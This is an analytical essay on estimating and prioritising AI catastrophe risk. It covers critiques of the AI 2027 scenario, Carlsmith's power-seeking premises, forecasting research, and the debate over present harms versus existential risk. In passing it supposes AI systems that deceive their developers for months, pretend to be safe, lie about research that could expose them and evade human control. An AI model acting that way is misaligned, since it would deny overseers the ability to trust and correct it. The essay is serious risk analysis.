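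*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that listing many alternative scenarios can push a probability estimate too high. Hardly anyone can judge whether a scenario has a 1% or a 0.2% chance of happening, but fifteen scenarios add up to 15% at 1% each and only 3% at 0.2% each. The scenarios may also share a step. If all fifteen require an AI system to deceive its developers for months, then misjudging how easily developers would notice makes all fifteen estimates wrong in the same direction.

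### Marcus on AI 2027

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares the appeal of *AI 2027* to that of the Linda problem and calls the story "a house of improbable longshots". He supposes that its darker ending depends on eight conditions, that each has a 5% chance, and that they are independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about 4 in 100 billion, and Marcus concludes that the chance of this ending within a decade is indistinguishable from zero. He describes 5% as generous. But the assumption of independence is doing much of the work, and it fits the story badly, because in *AI 2027* each advance in AI helps to produce the next. Suppose instead that the first condition has a 5% chance and that each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have come true:

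0.05 × 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.004

The result is 0.4%, about 100 million times Marcus's figure. That is still low, as the probability of one detailed scenario should be, but few people would call a 0.4% chance of human extinction negligible.

Marcus also treats delay as failure. He argues that one missed step would both push back the whole timeline and make the scenario fail. We could dismiss the danger only if a step never happened. If AI learned to do research in 2029 instead of 2027, the dates would be wrong but the danger would remain. In 2025 Marcus saw only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year, but by November 2026 METR was attributing most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI.

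The best defense of *AI 2027* is that it never claimed its whole story was likely, or that AGI would probably arrive by 2027. Marcus makes a similar point about its appendix on coding, which he calls thoughtful. Only one of the three forecasts there gives even a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027, so he says the appendix supports "could" and not "will". *AI 2027* would presumably agree, which leaves a complaint about presentation. That complaint is fair, because far more people will remember the thriller than the forecasts behind it.

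Marcus is most persuasive about where the story puts its detail. Agent-2 gets smarter every day because data centres full of its copies produce training data around the clock, but he points out that nobody knows how to produce good data of this kind for subjects such as war or trade policy. Then, where readers might want to know how Agent-3 works, they learn that the President has seen it in a briefing. The political scenes are vivid enough to distract readers from a technical step they might otherwise doubt. It is useful to check how any scenario divides its detail, because two pages on the reaction in the White House don't make the story more believable if the least certain step gets two sentences.

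Marcus overlooks one advantage of detail, which is that it makes writers easier to correct. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that only 4% of people will name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll about the most important problem. A prediction that "public concern will remain limited" would be more likely to come true but almost impossible to refute.

### Carlsmith's six premises

An argument can have several steps without being a story. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power over people would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could do with power over humans.

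Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
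| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These premises don't specify a company, country or technique, so each covers many scenarios, including the race ending of *AI 2027*. That makes them much more probable than the individual steps of a detailed scenario, but also harder to check.

Carlsmith was least confident about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thought that training AI systems against visible power-seeking might greatly reduce it, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults. But a system might pretend to be safe, and competition might tempt a company to release one it had doubts about. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the defeat of humanity. A world that had already let AI systems do that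 much damage would be in serious trouble, though it might still recover.

Carlsmith's result of about 5% is less precise than it looks. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that did not fit the premises. The figure also excludes existential catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

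In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note does not divide the increase among the premises, but his method allows readers to try their own numbers, as he encourages them to do. Powerful AI agents look far more likely today than they did in 2021. Someone who raised each of the first two premises to 95% for that reason, and changed nothing else, would get:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.09

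Progress in AI therefore nearly doubles the estimate for someone whose views about safety have not changed. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the middle of the table. Carlsmith doubted the fourth premise partly because he expected warning shots to come first and thought people might respond to them. The agent incidents of 2026 are arguably such warnings, so this premise now depends more on how companies and governments respond.

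### Too many stages

Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look much too unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver put Trump's chances at 2%, roughly what six stages at 50% each would give.

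Trump's nomination alone does not prove the forecast was bad, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points to clearer evidence of an error from partway through the race. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's reasoning would then have given him a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people first thought, and so more likely to survive the rest.

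Yudkowsky's main explanation, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters must multiply conditional probabilities, which requires them to imagine a world in which every earlier stage really happened, and that this is surprisingly hard.

The story with ten steps shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that dangerous AI is easy to build or hard to build. If it is easy, each step has a 95% chance. If it is hard, each has a 65% chance. Anyone who considers a step on its own will correctly give it 80%, the average of the two. But the chance of all ten is:

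(0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.31

That is nearly three times the 11% from multiplying ten 80% probabilities together. Once nine steps have happened, dangerous AI is almost certainly easy to build, so the tenth step has a 94% chance of happening.

Carlsmith discusses this problem and adds that people may hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so that each extra premise lowers the overall estimate too much. If ten steps each deserved 95%, the correct overall probability would be about 60%, but a forecaster who never went above 85% would get about 20%.

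As a check, he compressed his argument into three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. He admits that this doesn't do much to rule out bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also points out that a shorter argument can hide conditions that a longer one would reveal, and that some events really do require many things to happen. The mistake therefore lies in the probabilities people choose for the stages, not in multiplying them.

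The two fallacies tend to lead to opposite errors. Someone who judges a story as a whole is likely to overestimate its probability, while someone who splits it into stages and multiplies their probabilities may well underestimate it. Estimating the same event both ways is a useful check, because a large gap between the answers means that at least one is badly wrong. Close agreement, however, may only mean that the forecaster remembered the first answer.

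### Tests of forecasting skill

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested whether scenario training helps people forecast world politics. In the first year of a contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, they randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or no training.

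They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. On their version of the scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table gives the average scores of people who worked alone, grouped by when they made their forecasts while a question was open.

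| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across the whole experiment, scenario training was better than no training, and probability training was better still (p = 0.026). The differences were modest, but impressive for a lesson that took less than an hour.

The scenario group's lesson encouraged people to imagine more possible futures, but it also taught them to use decision trees, avoid incoherent scenarios and not expect too much change. Nobody in that group had to read anything like *AI 2027*. The other group learned to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. The experiment was therefore not a contest between stories and statistics. It suggests that imagining more futures helps a little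 if people do it with discipline, and that looking up past frequencies helps more.

Past frequencies are less useful for something that has never happened. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and concerned matters such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with history, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without such a death. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One question out of 85 is little evidence against the training, but people who assess catastrophes care most about this sort of surprise.

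Forecasts about AI often look decades ahead, much further than the tournament's forecasts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The study's Brier scores run from 0 to 1, so they are not comparable with those above.

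| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than other forecasters and gave fewer false alarms. When they gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Everyone became less accurate as the forecasts reached further ahead, and the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

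So forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless, but knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. AI changes quickly, so forecasting it is probably more like forecasting border changes than nuclear proliferation, or harder than either.

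Their data on nuclear war show how a forecaster's good record can mislead. A person who always calls catastrophe very unlikely will have an excellent record until one happens. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

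### What stories do to their readers

There is better evidence that stories help people think of harms they would otherwise miss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to fill in a form about the uses, benefits and possible harms of a healthcare AI system. One group started straight away. Another first read short AI-written stories in which such a system helped or harmed someone. A third discussed the stories with simulated experts first.

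Two coders sorted the harms into 17 types. In the group without stories, 79.1% of the answers fell into just three of them, which were poorer health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. The researchers measured how widely each group's answers were spread with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers of type i. The entropy is 0 if everyone names the same type of harm, and about 4.09 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17. Raising 2 to the power of H gives a number that is easier to picture, the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

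| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of harm types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5 |
| Stories only | 2.93 | 8 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13 |

Only the discussion group mentioned political and civic harms or violence that technology makes easier. The stories also widened the range of benefits people named, so their effect was not just to make people more pessimistic.

The study was small, its participants mostly had technical backgrounds, and the two coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the harms. The simulated experts may also have supplied some of the ideas. More fundamentally, entropy measures variety, so adding several absurd harms to a list would have raised its score. Absurd entries are a minor problem in a list of things to investigate, but they would seriously mislead anyone who treated the list's length as a measure of danger.

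A frightening story might also overwhelm its readers' judgement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid scenario set in the near future. The others were a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

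Field found no statistically significant difference in effect between the four texts. Opinions drifted slightly towards concern, and readers responded most favourably to Russell's sober summary. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many of these experts probably already had settled opinions, unlike forecasters asked to quickly estimate the probability of an invasion of Poland. The survey gives little reason to expect that one vivid story will unduly sway experts or convert a sceptic.

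### Adding a route to the list

Scenarios are therefore much better for noticing a possibility than for judging its probability. *AI 2027* may introduce a reader to the idea that an AI system might lie about research that could expose it. That reader has learned of a new route to catastrophe and can reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by any route, as a forecaster might after being reminded of Poland.

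Readers can't work out from the story alone how much to raise their estimate for the family of similar scenarios. They need outside evidence, such as how often models deceive their testers and how often monitors catch them. They also need the judgement of people who did not write the story, and *Dark Speculation* proposes insurance underwriters for this role. Once readers have allowed for the new route the story describes, more detail about who briefs the President should lower their estimate for that particular story without changing their estimate for the family.

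## Which risks should come first

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. If a regulator has ten investigators, each one it assigns to check welfare systems for bias is one fewer to test new models for dangerous abilities. Those who would put present harms first argue that these harms are certain, that identifiable people suffer them now, that we already know how to fix many of them, and that fixing them would also make a later catastrophe less likely.

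### The case for present harms

*Nature* took this side in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2024), quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Brookings, an American think tank, published a milder version of the case in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). The commentary accepts that humanity will eventually have to deal with existential risk, but argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems while resources are limited.

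Nobody needs to estimate the probability of a harm that has already happened. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large sums back. But a government choosing between projects still needs to know how much each one would reduce the harm. Retraining the officials, for example, might have prevented most of the false accusations or hardly any.

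Identifiable victims matter because they can have a claim to redress, which is a better argument for compensation than for prevention. The Dutch families have a claim against the government that wronged them, and telling them that their money had gone towards preventing a disaster in 2035 would be a poor answer. Roytburg and Miller describe the critics' fear as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative dangers. But the people whom next year's faulty welfare system will hurt are as anonymous today as the victims of a future pandemic. We could even call the victims of extinction identifiable, since they would include everyone alive.

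The remedy for a present harm is sometimes fairly clear. Brauner and Chan cite a health system's algorithm that was supposed to allocate care by need but measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. A better measure of need would remove much of that bias. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues contrast present problems with superintelligence. They think that predicting a superintelligent machine's tactics doesn't lead to concrete rules. But not knowing the remedy can be a reason to start early. A hospital can replace a bad measure fairly quickly once it decides to, whereas Brauner and Chan argue that even twenty years is little time to build global institutions to govern AI smarter than people.

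The claim that repairs also reduce later risk depends on how harms spread. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, which leads to failures of coordination and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. Their argument has the same gaps as the accumulative hypothesis and fits badly with the concern for identifiable victims. If the aim is to prevent a collapse, money should go to the harms that weaken institutions most, which could make biased hiring tools the lowest priority.

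Brookings also based its ranking on how remote dangerous AI seemed. It saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary technician, and it cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The AI-driven acceleration that METR reported in November 2026 has made that judgement out of date. Brookings also wrote that protective measures would become necessary as general intelligence approached, so its own reasoning now supports giving them a larger share of resources than it recommended in 2025.

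Richards and colleagues expect plenty of warning. They argue that someone would have to automate mines, chip factories, power stations and everything that connects them before an AI system could do without people, and that people could intervene at each major step. Such full automation is still a long way off. But these opportunities help only if people use them, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the June 2026 alert.

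### "Big bang, low bar"

Price's title is a slogan for a rule of risk management. The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He wanted a phrase as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation", so that scientists and journalists would notice when someone broke the rule.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that a failure could cost lives. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that it should be delayed. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked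 NASA engineers for their estimates, they gave figures of about 1 in 100 launches.

For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year:

3 / (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

Price rounds this to 1 in 10 million and treats it as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept.

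Price also argues that the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Emergency rooms accept the opposite error, treating many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one could be fatal. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would do enormous harm, so Price places a very heavy burden on anyone who dismisses one, including experts in the field. He thinks *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings so confidently.

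This is a strong reply to an editorial that wanted people to stop talking about doomsday, but a weaker one to Brookings or to Richards and colleagues, who would let some of the research continue with a smaller share of resources. A risk can easily be serious enough to deserve attention and still be the wrong place to spend the next million dollars if nobody knows how to reduce it.

The *Challenger* comparison also makes caution look harmless, since NASA only had to wait for warmer weather. If advanced AI were delayed for years, people whom better medicine would have saved could die, so a false alarm might do harm too. Price acknowledges that the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, while AI researchers are warning about machines that do not exist yet.

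### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can win an argument by raising the stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Suppose an unarmed stranger claims to have magic powers and threatens to kill a billion people unless you hand over your wallet. You put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion, so the expected loss from refusing is a thousandth of a life, and you keep your wallet. The stranger then raises the threat to a billion billion people. Unless you lower your probability in proportion, the expected loss is now a million lives, so you ought to hand over your wallet.

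Price answers that any practical response has to depend on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and a mugger has none. Price adds that the objection does not apply to AI at present, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. One survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found a median estimate for existential risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

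Richards and colleagues make a similar objection using Pascal's original wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. They are right about infinite losses, but the loss is finite in a calculation that counts only the 8 billion people alive today. They also point out that society spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a major strike is improbable. Astronomers can estimate that probability from craters and telescope surveys, but nobody can do the same for AI, so the comparison will mainly persuade people who already think the risk from AI is as small as the risk from asteroids.

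Price's answer addresses the probability of a catastrophe, but a funder needs to know how much a particular project would change that probability. The change might well be tiny, even if the risk is 10%.

### A comparison of two programmes

Suppose that a government can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A has a 0.9 probability of saving 1,000 lives, so it saves 900 lives on average. Programme B slightly reduces the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. If *d* is the size of that reduction, B saves more lives on average when:

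*d* × 8,000,000,000 > 900

*d* > 0.0000001125, or about 1 in 9 million

If the total risk were 5%, B would only have to remove about one part in 440,000 of it. That sounds easy, which is why people who count expected lives so often favour work on extinction. But small differences in *d* reverse that conclusion.

| Effect of B on the probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved by B | Better programme |
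|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | B |
| Lowers it by 1 in 10 million | 800 | A |
| Lowers it by 1 in 100 million | 80 | A |
| Raises it by 1 in 1 million | −8,000 | A |

No experiment could show which row is true. Researchers who study present harms can estimate what A would achieve, perhaps by counting deaths before and after a trial, but their records contain almost no information about *d*. Scenario writers estimate the total risk rather than *d*, and only roughly. The gap between Carlsmith's low and high estimates, about 1% and 40%, is about 3.5 million times the threshold that decides between A and B. Even an exact figure for the total risk would not show how much of it one programme would remove.

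The last row is a real possibility. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Suppose B has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in a million, a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount and a 10% chance of doing nothing:

0.5 × 8,000 − 0.4 × 8,000 = 800 lives

A wins narrowly. If the chance of making things worse is 38% instead of 40%, B saves 960 lives on average and wins. I doubt any forecaster can tell 38% from 40% in such a case.

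Loi and colleagues object to calculations like this because the probabilities are personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials. Price replies that the difference is one of degree, since nobody had run large statistical trials of the *Challenger* either. Even if it refuses to estimate *d*, a government that wants to save as many lives as possible and chooses A is acting as if *d* were below 1 in 9 million.

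### How much to spend altogether

The example assumed that the government had to take B's money from A, but the money could also come from people's other spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a society should give up to make AI safer. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

American government agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per head. Jones multiplies three numbers to estimate the ratio of spending on AI safety to all other consumption:

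0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8%

The first number is the effectiveness of spending, and means that 1% more spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its size. The second is the risk itself, 1%. The third is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption.

When Jones ran 10 million simulations of a fuller model with varying inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. His standard case gives 15.8%, but that drops to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as he assumes. He has no measurements behind the effectiveness figures, and in the simulations he assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove anywhere from none to nearly all of the avoidable risk, with every amount equally likely. So his answer depends on how much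 spending reduces the risk, which is much the same unknown as in the choice between A and B.

Jones does refute the common criticism, which Loi and colleagues make, that the case for preventing extinction works by multiplying a small probability across almost endless future generations. His model reaches large sums even though it counts only people who are already alive.

It also changes what counts as generous funding. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. Loi and colleagues complain that AI safety gets outsized resources, and mention $336 million from Open Philanthropy, which is about a thousandth of Jones's figure for a single year. Both could be right, since AI safety may receive far more than work on present harms and still receive far less than it should. In that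 case, the extra money ought to come from the wider economy, and work on present harms need not lose any funding.

### What the sum leaves out

Counting expected lives gives no weight to the Dutch scandal, a wrongful arrest or a biased tool's rejection of a job application unless somebody died. It also ignores who gains and who loses. If Programme A would save people whom an earlier AI system had injured while its owners profited, many would think those people had a stronger claim to be saved than the same number of other people.

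Loi and colleagues add that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. A court that knowingly convicted an innocent man could not justify it by the crimes this deterred. On this view, a government that runs a discriminatory welfare system has a duty to stop, whatever *d* turns out to be. I find this more persuasive than any argument from certainty, but it covers only some present harms. Governments do not commit most voice-cloning fraud, for example, and they must decide how much to spend on preventing it, as with other crimes.

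People who prioritise catastrophic risks can appeal to rights too. A company that recklessly endangered billions of people would violate their rights, and the poorest would probably suffer first in any catastrophe short of extinction. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, but object to a kind of arithmetic that is bound to override every other concern. Their objection applies even if the stakes are finite. If B lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average, and hardly any programme against present harms could match that. A government could respond by meeting its duties of repair first and using expected lives saved only to divide the remaining resources.

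### Precaution and the scope of a choice

The precautionary principle says, very roughly, that we should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm, which might seem to avoid the need for such sums. Drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh (2025) argues in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that the principle's advice depends on how many choices we consider at once.

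Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies ask to release 1,000 AI models over several years, and each adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. Every model is a hundred times safer than the limit requires. But the risk from all of them together is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.01

That is ten times the limit. The regulator should approve every release if it considers them one by one, but should stop the series if it considers them together. The principle doesn't settle which approach is correct. Vredenburgh thinks it may even require going ahead with a single release, because the benefits are large and the added risk is very small. Judging by the response to climate change, politicians probably won't choose to consider the releases together.

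Price's aviation standard has the same problem. If each model counts as a flight, 1,000 models that meet his limit carry a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. If the whole development of AI counts as one flight, each of those models can carry a risk of only about 1 in 10 billion. A regulator could set a limit for the whole series and deduct each model's risk from it, although this would require estimates that nobody can make well today.

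Vredenburgh also explains why waiting for a warning works better for some risks than for others. A serious accident might build support for strict rules on a technology that could cause a sudden catastrophe, as accidents did for nuclear power. A system that weakens gradually may give no such warning. Before the financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures to prompt stricter rules before the whole system became fragile. Central banks now run stress tests to check how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh would like similar tests of how vulnerable other parts of society are to AI.

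Deliberately waiting for an accident is also morally suspect. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope that a disaster would win support for a ban would be using the victims as a means to protect everyone else.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some researchers think the choice between present and future risks is partly a false one. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue from path dependence, which means that early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. For example, a government that buys welfare software without the right to inspect it may find that every later supplier expects the same terms. By the time it buys something far more capable, it will have no experience of auditing AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also think that people who work on immediate problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who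 look further ahead. But path dependence also means that if lawmakers write a bad rule for an imagined superintelligence, it could be just as hard to undo.

Price adds that limited time and money are a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, and notes that Sætra and Danaher made similar points in 2023. Hospitals already pay for both hand-washing campaigns against infections that occur every week and backup generators that may never run.

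Brauner and Chan, who helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argue that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. Developers do not know how to make AI behave exactly as they intend, and competition rewards them for releasing it too early. I think they are right about competition, because a rule that makes companies test a product before release can cover both bias and dangerous abilities. The other cause is so general that it may not lead to a shared remedy. Replacing spending with a better measure of need would fix much of the health algorithm's bias, but it would not stop a model from deceiving its testers.

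There is more agreement about specific measures. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others from the AI 2027 team wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. Several of them had met at a workshop and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, but found none. The table includes some of the measures the whole group supports, with examples of how each could help.

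| Measure | Against present harms | Against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find biased decisions | Find models that evade human control |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees can report harm that a company hides | Employees can report a secret and dangerous advance |
| No AI control of critical systems | An ordinary error is less likely to cut off power or water | A hostile system has less power to misuse |
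| Technical experts in government | Officials can check the software they buy | Officials can follow rapid progress |

Brauner and Chan would add public oversight of large-scale computing power and have companies move money from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society.

*Bridging the gap* proposes basing AI policy on what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. This is a sensible way to pass a law on audits, but somebody then has to decide what the auditors will look for. If they spend a month checking for biased lending decisions, they have less time to check for deception.

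### Where the choice is real

The two fields overlap less in their research than in the policies they support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that they meet most directly on the question of whose values AI should follow. Moral reasoning was a theme in about 31% of the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, compared with 10% of papers that did not engage with the other field. None of the 59 worked on making AI robust against attack, while 20% of the disengaged papers did. Methods for involving affected people in decisions about AI appeared almost only in ethics papers, and methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning only in safety papers. The skills differ enough that a funder often has to choose which kind of specialist to hire.

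A rule that reduces one risk can also make another worse. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on publishing AI models and training data might help keep a dangerous system under control, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A government that cares about both kinds of risk would have to decide case by case, perhaps by restricting only the most capable models and giving approved researchers access to them.

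They also claim that giving priority to existential risk may hinder work on known harms, but that giving priority to known harms doesn't hinder work on existential risk. I don't see why the two would differ. If the regulator's ten investigators are all checking welfare systems, none of them can test dangerous models. The claim would hold if work on present harms reduced existential risk enough to make up for the lost testing, but that needs evidence.

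Splitting the budget is often better than ranking the risks, because the first few specialists working on a risk usually achieve more than the last few. Suppose the benefit of each kind of work grows with the square root of its funding, so that four times the money does twice as much good. A funder who thinks a given sum does twice as much good when spent on preventing catastrophe should then spend 80% of the budget there and 20% on present harms. If the funder thinks it does 100 times as much good, the share for present harms falls to about 0.01%. Diminishing returns therefore justify a substantial share for present harms only when the funder's estimates of how much good each kind of spending does are fairly close. Otherwise, a substantial share needs a separate justification, such as a government's duty to repair the harm it has done.

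## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction hypothesis claims that merely talking about AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. This goes further than the obvious point that a funder who moves money from bias audits to preventing catastrophe leaves less for present harms. The argument over the hypothesis began in 2023 and intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the post passed 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" among people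 who had not known that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

The crowding-out hypothesis compares the real world with one in which people talk less about catastrophe, so it can be true even while attention to present harms is growing. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories a month about AI fraud, bias and job losses. After a wave of extinction warnings, they print 140 of these stories a month, plus 60 about extinction. If they would otherwise have printed 160 stories about present harms, the warnings crowded out 20. If they would have printed only 120, the warnings added 20. The count is 140 in both cases, so counting stories can't distinguish between them.

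The hypothesis also combines at least four claims:

- People worry less about present harms after hearing about catastrophe.
- Journalists give present harms fewer or less prominent stories.
- Funders, universities and agencies assign less money and fewer staff to them.
- Lawmakers spend less time on them or pass weaker rules.

Talk of catastrophe could make the public less concerned about present harms, or it could take up time that policymakers would otherwise spend on them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because voters could worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a parliamentary committee spends its only hearing on AI discussing superintelligence.

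### The dispute of autumn 2026

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, stated the hypothesis most plainly in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He said that we should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that it was drowning out a thousand other problems already on their way. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He fears that if panic about AI focuses on extinction, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He gave no figures to support this concern.

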